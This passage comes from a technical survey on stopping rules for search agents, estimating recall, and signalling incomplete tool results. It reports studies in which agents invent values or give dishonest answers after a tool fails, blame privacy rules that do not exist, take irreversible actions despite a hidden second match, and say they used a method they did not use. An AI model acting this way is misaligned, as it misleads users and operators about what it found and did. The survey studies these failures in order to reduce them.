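Luo had chosen the threshold so that at least 90% of the judge's approvals would be correct. On the 100 questions used to set it, 10 of the 11 approvals were correct. Eleven cases are too few to set a threshold reliably, and on the test questions the share of correct approvals fell to 62%.

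A judge also has several chances to make the same mistake. Suppose it wrongly approves stopping 10% of the time and the agent consults it after each of five searches. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong approval, which would end the search, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Luo had earlier trained a judge to answer only yes or no. It ranked possible stopping points better than the untrained model did, but accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because it stopped too readily. Training it to list the gaps as well brought accuracy back up to 35.5%.

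Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, tried to make such checks cheaper. CoVeR uses a small model to convert each expected fact and each retrieved sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates how far the evidence is from covering the worst-supported fact:

margin = the largest value, over all expected facts, of (1 − similarity to the closest sentence)

If the margin is above 0.16, some expected fact has no similar sentence yet, so the agent searches again without consulting the verifier. Otherwise the verifier decides whether to search again. For the film question, the first two searches found only the director of *Remember the Day*, who died in 1982. The margin was 0.18, so CoVeR skipped the verifier both times. The third search found that John Gavin, who died in 1938, had directed the other film. The margin fell to 0.13, the verifier approved,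 and the agent answered correctly.

CoVeR skipped 62% of the verifier's checks on HotpotQA and 68% on 2WikiMultihopQA, with accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of checking every time. It still needs the verifier because a sentence about *Cast Up by the Sea* may closely resemble the expected fact about its director without naming the director. A rule that used only similarity never stopped the search when it was made as safe as the verifier.

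These are the main results side by side:

| Method | What it decides | Saving | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | Whether every expected fact has support | 2–18% of search rounds | Loss of more than 2 points ruled out |
| Luo's judge | Whether the evidence is sufficient | 3.7% of searches | Loss of 0.6 points |
| CoVeR | Whether to consult the verifier | 62–68% of verifier checks | Within 0.3 points |

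CoVeR skips two-thirds of the verifier's checks, but this saves little time in practice. In HALT's timing test, the verifier took only 5–7% of the total time, so skipping that many checks would have saved less than 5%. CoVeR also sometimes makes the agent search for longer, which could cancel out the saving.

All three methods were designed for questions with one short answer and tested on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. HALT and CoVeR also require a checklist, written in advance, of what a full answer would contain. They could be adapted to the 16 universities, because the agent can list the universities before it starts. For the mRNA vaccine trials, nobody can write the checklist without already having the answer. An agent would instead have to estimate how many trials it has missed, which the next section covers.

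### Questions that have no answer

When no answer is available, the right response is to abstain by answering "unknown", asking the user to clarify, or pointing out the problem with the question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) argues that this is harder for agents than for models that only answer questions. An agent may discover the problem only after using its tools, when it may already have done something it can't undo. According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), *Agentic Abstention* (2026) found that agents rarely stop when no answer is available.

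Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten models on 889 multi-step questions that nobody could properly answer. Some rested on a false premise, some asked for a fact that nobody knows, and some left out necessary information. A question of the first kind might ask which river flows through the birthplace of the first person to walk on Mars. The agents could make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are the results for six of the models:

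| Model | Declined for the right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best of the ten models correctly declined to answer less than half the time. Among the others, when GPT-5.4 failed, it had nearly always answered anyway, whereas Qwen3.6-27B had usually run out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B made up the fewest answers, but mainly because it so often gave no answer.

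Access to a search tool made nine of the ten models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 5 declined correctly on 39.6% of the questions without search and on 26.8% with it. A likely reason is that each search returns text on a related subject, which makes the question seem answerable. The models did best on questions with false premises, which a page can contradict directly. They did worst on questions with missing information, where they tended to assume a meaning and answer anyway.

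Agents also kept searching after finding sufficient reason to decline. Depending on the model, the agent searched at least once more in 12–58% of the runs in which it had found or stated such a reason.

The test was demanding in some ways, since the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes and didn't tell them they could decline to answer. They also didn't ask for a final answer when an agent had used all eight searches without giving one. A harness that did ask might have gotten correct refusals or guesses from some of those runs. In a manual check of 89 questions, nine failed the researchers' own quality criteria.

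Chandradevan and colleagues took ordinary questions and removed the answers from the source. For each of 300 HotpotQA questions, they deleted the relevant articles, and any other passage containing the answer, from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned its five best matches every time, so a failed search looked just like a successful one. The agents had permission to answer "unknown":

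| Agent | Answered "unknown" | Wrong | Correct from memory | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3% | 84.3% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 48.7% | 9.3% | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 28.3% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% | 49.7% | 41.3% | 3.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 3.5 |

(The remaining runs ended without an answer. The figures for wrong answers may be somewhat too high, because an automatic text comparison graded them.)

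The newest and strongest models almost never answered "unknown". This was less risky for Claude Opus 5.5 than for the others, since it often produced the correct answer from memory, but it was still wrong about half the time. A user could not easily tell which answers came from the search and which from memory.

The number of searches is also a poor guide to which error an agent has made. Qwen3-32B usually searched once and then answered, even though the answer wasn't there to find. Its mistake was answering at all, not stopping too early, because a second search couldn't have helped.

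### Why one threshold can't remove both errors

A judge like Luo's scores the evidence for sufficiency, and the agent stops when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some early stops, but no threshold can distinguish an answer the agent hasn't found yet from one that doesn't exist, because the score is low in both cases. The agent should keep searching in the first case but stop and report that it found nothing in the second.

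The agent needs a second estimate, of whether another search is likely to help:

| | Another search is likely to help | Another search is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports a full answer** | Answer | Answer |
| **The evidence does not** | Keep searching | Report what is missing, or answer "unknown" |

In the bottom right cell, an agent asked for a list can still give a useful partial answer. If it has found grades for 12 universities and run out of ideas for the other four, it can give the student the 12 and name the four whose grades it did not find.

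Splitting the decision in two still leaves a trade-off in each half, because both estimates are uncertain. Chandradevan and colleagues measured this for programs that try to detect a failed search from its results. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, they compared a small model that rates how well passages fit a query, at two thresholds, with a large language model that judges the passages more strictly. These are the results on 257 questions that people had typed into Google:

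| Detector | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, strict threshold | 25.7% | 4.3% |
| Small model, looser threshold | 46.3% | 8.2% |
| Large language model | 61.1% | 28.4% |

Each step down the table catches more of the hopeless searches and also interrupts more of the useful ones.

The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Roh and Han gave their smaller agent 1,000 HotpotQA questions and all of Wikipedia to search, it answered only 109 correctly. The verifier found full support for 64 questions, and the agent answered about 25 of those correctly. If the agent had answered "unknown" to the other 936, it would have withheld about 852 wrong answers and 84 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

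## Estimating what a search has missed

An agent can't calculate its recall from the search results alone, because they don't show how many relevant items exist. For example, an agent that has found 50 mRNA vaccine trials begun in 2024 has a recall of 100% if there are 50 such trials, but 25% if there are 200.

The agent can still estimate the total. Ecologists have done this since the 1890s for animals they can't count one by one, and people who screen documents for medical reviews and lawsuits have their own methods.

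### The overlap between two searches

Suppose that one search finds 40 trials, a second, independent search finds 30, and 20 trials appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's trials (20 of 40). If it was equally good at finding the trials that the first search missed, it found about half of all trials, so the total is about twice 30:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two searches found 50 different trials (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about 10 are missing. This method is called capture-recapture, after the practice of marking the animals in one catch and counting how many appear in the next. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70, so the searches may have missed anywhere from 0 to about 20 trials.

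A more serious problem is that searches tend to find the same well-known items. Suppose that 75 trials exist, of which 25 are well known and 50 are obscure:

| | Well-known trials | Obscure trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Found by the first search | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the second search | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 1 | 24 | 25 |

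The agent sees the same 40, 30 and 20 as before and again estimates a total of 60, but the searches have missed 25 trials rather than 10. The formula gives the right answer within each group (20 × 20 / 16 = 25 and 20 × 10 / 4 = 50), but it underestimates the combined total because the well-known trials raise the overlap. Trials that neither search could find would increase the error without changing any number the agent sees.

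*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 by comparing the results of six search engines. They recognized that the engines favored the same pages, so their estimate was a lower bound. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalyzed the data, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others, and got a total about 2.5 times as large.

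The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations by extracting them in two ways, by label and by name. Authors need to use only one of the two, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, and this small overlap inflated the estimate. An agent that searched an American trial register and then a European one could have the same problem.

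### Items that turn up only once

Agents usually run more than two searches, and the number of items that appear only once is then informative. Suppose that an agent's searches return 120 results in total, covering 50 different trials. Of these, 18 appear once, 9 appear twice and the rest more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next result is a new trial is the number seen once divided by the number of results:

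18 / 120 = 15%

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many trials exist from the numbers seen once and twice:

estimated total = 50 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 68

If many trials have turned up only once and few have turned up twice, most trials are hard to find, so many more probably haven't turned up at all. Here, an estimated 18 of 68 trials (26%) are missing. This is higher than 15% because obscure trials make up a smaller share of search results than of all trials.

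Both formulas treat the results as independent random draws. Chao1 allows some items to be rarer than others but gives only a lower bound. Good-Turing is unreliable with few results, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on it alone may stop too early. If an agent's first six results were two trials, each appearing three times, Good-Turing would estimate a zero chance of finding a new one.

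The agent also has to recognize when two results refer to the same thing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied these formulas to text that language models had produced. When the researchers merged only very similar wordings, nearly every item looked new and the estimated total seemed unlimited. When they merged more loosely, the same data gave estimates of about 191 for one task and 550 for another. For clinical trials, registration numbers would solve much of this problem.

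### How document reviewers decide when to stop

A systematic review tries to find every study on a medical or scientific question. Reviewers may start with thousands of abstracts, and software can rank them so that those most likely to be relevant come first. Lawyers use similar software to find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. Both reviewers and lawyers have to decide when to stop reading.

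The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated this rule on 21 collections of documents that people had already screened in full. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but recall was below 95% in 39% of cases.

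Another unreliable approach is to read a random sample first, use it to estimate the total number of relevant documents, and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated the results for a sample of 1,000 from 20,000 documents, 500 of which were relevant. In 48% of cases, the estimate would be so low that reviewers would stop before reaching 95% recall, and in another 29% it would be so high that they would read everything.

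Their own method takes the random sample at the end, from the documents that nobody has read. Suppose that reviewers have read 1,000 of 2,000 abstracts, found 95 relevant ones and want at least 95% recall:

1. They work out how many misses would be too many. With five relevant abstracts left, recall would be exactly 95% (95 of 100), so six would be too many.
2. They read unread abstracts in random order.
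3. After each one, they calculate how likely it is that they would have found so few relevant abstracts if six were left.
4. They stop when this probability falls below 5%.

If they find no more relevant abstracts, they can stop after 393 and skip the other 607. If they find one, they have to read more. In the simulations, this method missed the target in 3.29% of cases and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the latest documents in the ranking as if they were a random sample missed the target in 0.95% of cases and saved 17%.

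The method saves the least work when relevant documents are rare. In one collection, only 47 of 5,999 documents were relevant. After the software had found 45 of them, reviewers would have had to show that fewer than three relevant documents were left among the remaining 5,029.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections. These are the results for five of them, with a recall target of 95% where the method has a target:

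| Method | Missed the target | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% |
| QuantCI (estimates recall from the software's relevance scores) | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden set of known relevant documents | 0% | 100% |
| Estimate from an initial random sample | 51% | 89% |
| Fixed run of irrelevant documents | No target | 34% |

(The figures are rounded and average over all the settings that the researchers tried, which may be why the last rule did so badly.)

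Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test never missed a recall target. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) proposed QuantCI, which missed an 80% target in 3% of simulations. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, though the team published its code and data. The safe methods require a lot of extra reading. After reaching 95% recall, reviewers using Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test would still have read 34% of the remaining documents on average.

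Repke and colleagues also found that searches often stop turning up relevant documents for a while and then find more, perhaps when the software reaches a new cluster of them. Most stopping rules ended the search too early, during one of these pauses.

**Legal review.** Lawyers often accept lower recall. Under Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, reviewers first find 10 relevant documents by random sampling, then run the main review until it has found all 10 again. If the review's recall were 70%, the chance of finding all 10 would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) shows that nine documents are enough to establish 70% recall with 95% confidence. But the rule depends on consistent judgments. If a reviewer wrongly rejected one of the 10, the review would go on much longer.

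Reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed a test on 45,004 documents in which a generative AI tool had a recall of 87.7% and an older machine-learning process had 64.4%. Both figures came from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert considered 73 relevant, so the 95% intervals were wide (78–94% and 52–75%). Junior lawyers made the final decision in the older process and rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Without that step, the older process had a recall of 97.2%.

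*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* reports that 57 of 96 published reviews that let software exclude some documents didn't specify their stopping rule.

### Estimates for search agents

Researchers have rarely tested these methods on language-model search agents. The closest test is in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026), which describes a system that looks for makers of semiconductor equipment. A language model extracts companies, products, business sectors and locations from web pages, and the system uses gaps in the results to decide where to look next.

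After five rounds, the system had found 664 items, of which 587 had appeared in only one round and 51 in exactly two. Chao1 gives an estimated total of 664 + 587² / (2 × 51) = 4,042, so the system had found about 16.4% of it. The system had also found 19 of the 195 companies on a separate list, or 9.7%.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all four kinds of item and the second only companies. The estimate of 4,042 also seems unreliable. It falls outside the paper's 95% interval for it, 469 to 1,035, and a curve fitted to the number of items found in each round gives a total of 1,136. The system never reads a page twice and looks for what it hasn't found, so few items have a chance to appear again, which would make the Chao1 estimate too high.

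In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) use an invented example to work out what the overlap between several agents can establish. Three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those 200. Each AI reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12.

Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 that the other missed, and both found 6. This implies that the search missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 papers, so its recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. The bound holds if the second reviewer is at least as likely to nominate a paper that the first nominated as one that the first didn't. Overlap can't establish a minimum recall, because all three reviewers may overlook any number of good papers. To establish one,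 the experts would have to read a random sample of the 800 papers that no AI reviewer nominated.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on a different problem, using it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. A separate program counted every action, so the estimates could be compared with the true number. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data.

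But when Theodoro used only the two logs that the experiment had interrupted at the same time, the interval contained the true value in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation where the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that a third record couldn't detect, it did so 18.7% of the time. The intervals in that simulation were barely wider than usual, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the output.

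A search agent breaks the assumptions of these methods in several ways:

| What the agent does | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Rewords the same query for the same search engine | Too low |
| Reads only the top-ranked results | Too low |
| Avoids pages it has read and looks for gaps | Too high |
| Counts one item under two names as two | Too high |
| Includes wrong items, which often appear only once | Too high |

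*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested agents on finding the papers that had inspired a piece of research. About half of the right papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The first search returned about two-thirds of the right papers the agent did see, and follow-up searches added few. If the follow-ups kept returning the same papers, a capture-recapture estimate would suggest that the agent had found nearly everything.

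The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) redirects or stops an agent when its searches return few new documents. A temporary pause in discoveries could mislead this controller, just as it could mislead a rule that stops a search after a run of irrelevant documents.

Agents may also fail to use an estimation method when told to. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was told to use capture-recapture to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a group of sources held, because the sources contained copies of the same documents. The agent named the method but instead scaled up from about 30 documents per source, although it had already downloaded the data needed to identify copies.

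To make the searches more independent, a developer could run separate agents that use different search engines and don't see each other's results. The developer could also check the results against a list of known items. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, did this for its own literature search, which had found 95% of the relevant papers cited by two earlier surveys. The survey describes this figure as relative recall, since papers that earlier surveys cite may be easier to find than others.

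The most reliable method is to read a random sample of the unread documents, which requires a list of them. Nobody has such a list for the web, but a company has one for its own files. Suppose an agent searches customer complaints for reports of a fault, finds 100, and leaves 5,000 complaints unread. If it then reads 300 of those at random and none mentions the fault, it can be 95% confident it has missed no more than about 50 reports, which puts its recall at 67% or higher.

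## Telling the agent that something is missing

An agent only needs to estimate what it has missed when nobody can tell it. A program that cuts a result usually has this information and can pass it on. An incompleteness signal is anything in a result that shows the agent that content is missing or that the search failed. Suppose that an agent asks for the company's 310 unpaid invoices and the tool returns at most 100. The tool's developer could choose any of these, from least to most explicit:

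| Signal | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| None | 100 invoices |
| Text notice | 100 invoices and "Some results may be missing" |
| Structured field | 100 invoices, `"total": 310` and `"has_more": true` |
| Explicit error | `"isError": true` and "310 invoices match, but the limit is 100" |
| Instruction | Any of the above and "Call `list_invoices` again with `offset: 100`" |

An error is hard to overlook because it normally replaces the data, but the agent then also loses the 100 invoices. Those might have been enough if the user only wanted to know whether any invoice was unpaid.

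### One hidden record, five kinds of result

Zhao and colleagues compared several of these signals directly, because they changed only what the search returned. In each of 16 tasks, such as canceling a flight reservation, two records matched the user's description. These are the shares of runs in which the models went ahead with the irreversible action:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
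|---|---|---|
| One record, no signal | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The note made no difference to the earlier models. When the researchers asked them separately, most of these models could say that other records might exist, but most of those that did so still went ahead in most runs.

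The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) did respond to the note, but the tool attached it to every result, so they also held back in more than 85% of the runs where only one record matched. A count of matches avoids this problem because the agent can tell one match from two.

What the user says can make a count more or less effective. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and a count in the search result showed that the folder held one item. Among 27 earlier models, 67% of runs went ahead when the user said nothing about the contents, compared with 28% when the user said the folder was empty. The models apparently treated the user's statement as something to check. But when the user said there was only one matching reservation, 18 models went ahead more often (78% instead of 65%), although the count contradicted the user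 there too.

When a limit appears only in a tool's description, an agent can easily forget it by the time the result arrives. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox and a customer database. The search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions include this limit. A model that received exactly five calendar events assumed there were no others and answered from those five. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the benchmark's tasks, so such mistakes must be rare for it.

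### Status "error" and status "ok"

Sethi and colleagues studied what a model reports when a tool returns nothing usable. Each of their 1,024 requests asked for one exact value, such as a bank account balance, from one of 16 fictional business systems. The model had to call a tool, and repeating the call always returned the same unusable result.

They counted a response as dishonest in two cases. The model might give a value that the result didn't support, without any warning, or it might decline for an invented reason, such as not being able to access account balances when the tool existed for exactly that purpose. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide. With a typical system prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.10% of responses were dishonest:

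| What the tool returned | Status in the envelope | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

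Each row covers 86 requests, so the 3.5% for truncated responses is only three cases.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the envelope signals the failure, but the table doesn't quite support this. Among the six types with the status "ok", the rate varied from 3.5% to 45.3%, so the content mattered a great deal. The researchers also never returned the same content under both statuses. A timeout gives the model nothing to repeat, whereas "[REDACTED]" appears where the answer should be. As future work, they suggest converting silent failures into explicit errors, which would better test the effect of the status itself.

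The system prompt also affected the rate. It was 10.17% without the instruction to rely on the tool's output and 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though the researchers measured the second figure with a somewhat different procedure. They examined the prompts of nine such frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

**Declaring failure first.** The most effective remedy was an instruction to write one of these two lines before answering:

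```text
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The instruction told the model to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, such as when it returned an error, an empty result or a redacted value. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or six of 688. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. With CrewAI's prompt, the status line lowered the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the business systems that the researchers had held back for testing.

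A program can also read the line and stop a failed lookup from going further. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the rest of its response was an honest report more than 99% of the time.

These findings warrant caution for two main reasons. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment couldn't show how often a model would write `FAILED` above a usable result. Most of the findings also come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models showed the same general pattern, but apparently they weren't tested with the status line.

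**Invented privacy rules.** *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026, a different Singh from the one in the ToolUniverse audit) reports a much higher rate of fabrication. Singh gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, four kinds of useless result with a success status. A judge model classified 56.6% of the 396 valid responses as fabrication. But this category included replies such as "no transactions found" after an empty list, so much of the 56.6% consists of unsupported claims of absence rather than invented data.

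The models reported a failure most often when the data field contained `null`. Singh suggests that a null value looks more like a failed lookup than an empty list does, which would make it a weak sign that the result is incomplete.

Singh then added a sentence to the system prompt about protecting privacy and not sharing confidential information. The share of responses that blamed a nonexistent rule rose from 0.25% (one case) to 3.95% (15 cases). After one failed lookup of a patient's allergies, for example, the model said it couldn't access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols". Such an answer gives the user no reason to try again, and the company that runs the agent sees what looks like a proper refusal instead of a broken tool.

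### Two very different rates for truncated results

Truncation led to dishonest responses in 3.5% of cases in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, but partial data led to wrong answers in 38.3% of runs in RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues' test environment. The rates probably differ mainly because of what information remained after the cut.

Suppose a tool cuts a list of Harbour Foods' five invoices after the third. If the user asked for the amount of invoice A-105, the agent can see that the invoice is missing and would have to invent a number to answer. If the user asked for the total, the agent can add up the three amounts it received and get a believable answer. Sethi and colleagues' requests were like the question about A-105, because the cut always removed the one value the user wanted. Many tasks in RetryRealistic were like the question about the total.

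The two rates therefore measure different mistakes. The 3.5% mostly reflects dishonesty, since the lack of a value to report was visible to the model, while the 38.3% mostly reflects a failure to notice that something was missing, since the agent treated what it had as sufficient.

The studies also used different models and scoring, and RetryRealistic's tasks were longer, so what remained after the cut may not explain the whole gap. But within RetryRealistic alone, replacing the partial data with a denial more than halved the wrong answers.

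This also limits how much the status line can help. An agent with half a sales table has a usable number and would probably write `retrieval_status: OK` above it. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction never to invent values failed with partial data, apparently for the same reason. When the task is to compute a total, a row count would be more useful, because an agent that receives 100 rows and a count of 310 can see that rows are missing without already suspecting it.

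### A search tool that can refuse

Unlike a database, a search engine that ranks passages by relevance can't count its matches exactly. It returns the highest-ranked passages even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues tested having the tool return a refusal instead.

They used the questions whose answers they had deleted from the source, and had the tool refuse every search on them. Nothing in the prompt or the tool's description mentioned that this could happen. The table gives the share of questions that the agents answered with "unknown", averaged over two sets of questions. The three models are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5:

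| What the search returned | Three models | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| Only the code `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 57.3% |
| The code, an explanation and advice on what to do | 92.5% | 80.7% |

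Telling the agent that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Advice to try a different query or answer "unknown" helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no evidence had a much weaker effect, raising the share of "unknown" answers only to 32.3%.

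The warning had little effect, probably because the passages were still there. Among wrong answers that weren't refusals, 65% copied words from an irrelevant passage.

The empty list worked surprisingly well, given how often Li and colleagues' models treated one as proof that nobody worked in engineering. The questions may explain the difference. An empty list can be read as an answer of zero to "How many people work in engineering?", but it can't be read as an answer to "Who directed this film?"

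Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly responded to the refusal. They answered "unknown" to 3.2% of the questions with it and 1.4% without it. They mostly answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions. The instruction in the system prompt had a larger effect, raising the share of "unknown" answers to 17.3%.

That gain had a price. On the 257 questions that people had typed into Google, the instruction changed Claude Opus 5.5's answers as follows:

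| Answer | Usual prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| Correct, from memory | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Wrong | 52.9% | 50.6% |

Nearly all the new "unknown" answers replaced correct ones, so they did little to reduce errors. They are still reasonable if the user needs an answer that the source supports.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models that a note alone was enough to stop in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the model could not have answered from memory there. Its memory may contain the director of a film, but not which Sophia Silva wants to cancel a flight.

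Search-R1, the open model trained to use a search engine, did worst, answering "unknown" to fewer than 1% of the questions after an explained refusal. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning referred to a finding that no search had returned.

These results depend on a perfect signal. The researchers knew which questions were unanswerable, so the tool never refused a search that could have succeeded. A real search tool would have to predict which questions are unanswerable. With the three detectors compared earlier, Qwen3-8B answered "unknown" to 29.2%, 45.1% and 53.7% of the unanswerable Google questions, compared with 15.2% without a detector and 90.7% with a perfect signal.

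### Instructions the agent can't follow

A truncation notice can include instructions for getting the missing content. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analyzed 600 recorded sessions of coding agents, in which 518 tool results contained a truncation notice. Of these notices, 468 also suggested a next step, such as a more specific search. Agents made a narrower query next in 76.9% of the cases with a suggestion, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases without one. No agent repeated the same command.

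This was not an experiment, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. The recordings also don't show whether the agents recovered the right content.

Bad advice in an error message can be worse than none. For *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included advice on what to do next, and about half of that advice depended on something the server couldn't know, such as whether the caller had a terminal. Of the 67 pieces of advice about login problems, 62 involved running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page, which a human developer can do but an agent with only the server's tools can't.

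Xu and Wu then made tool calls fail in the middle of tasks and varied the error message. The agents were five OpenAI models with no terminal. These are the shares of tasks that they still completed after two kinds of failure:

| Error message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and advice of the kind servers give now | 45% | 6% |
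| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the existing kind of advice was a terminal command. Agents that received only the cause usually logged in again with one of their own tools, but most gave up when the command was added. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models tested, fell from 75% to 6%, and it often told the user to sign in instead. Xu and Wu attribute this to newer models following written instructions more literally.

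For the rate limit, which restricts how many calls a client can make in a given time, the existing advice was "Wait before retrying," and the agents rarely called again. The vague message "Operation failed." did much better than an accurate explanation because the agents that received it tried again. But in this experiment the second call always succeeded immediately, whereas a real server might have rejected it again.

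When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a number in the wrong format, the wording of the error message hardly mattered, because the agent could see what to fix. The wording of a truncation notice probably matters more, because the agent can't see the missing records. A notice can also suggest a step the agent can't take. For example, some harnesses save the full output to a file and give the model its path, which doesn't help an agent with no tool to open the file.

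### Page safety

*Stratum*, the memory system for coding agents, has a "page safety" rule that no tool ever truncates silently. Each response includes the page number, the number of pages, a `has_more` flag, the agent's remaining token budget and a hint about what is on the page. An agent that finds the function it needs on page 2 of 3 can then stop, knowing that it skipped a page.

The designers' experiment compared agents that inherited notes from an earlier session with agents that didn't. Agents with the notes identified the file that caused a bug in 21 of 24 trials, against 6 of 24 for agents without them. This is evidence that the notes helped, but no group used the same tools without the page information, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped. Zhao and colleagues' results with a count and a `has_more` flag are better evidence on that point.

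A tool can follow this rule and still fail to inform the model if the harness then cuts the response. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes an agent that diagnosed faults from recordings of activity in a Linux system. The agent's harness cut long JSON results at a fixed length. In the results it cut, one list near the beginning reached the model in 99.3% of calls, and another further on in only 4.7%. A `has_more` field at the end of a long result would usually be cut too, so it is safer to put it at the beginning.

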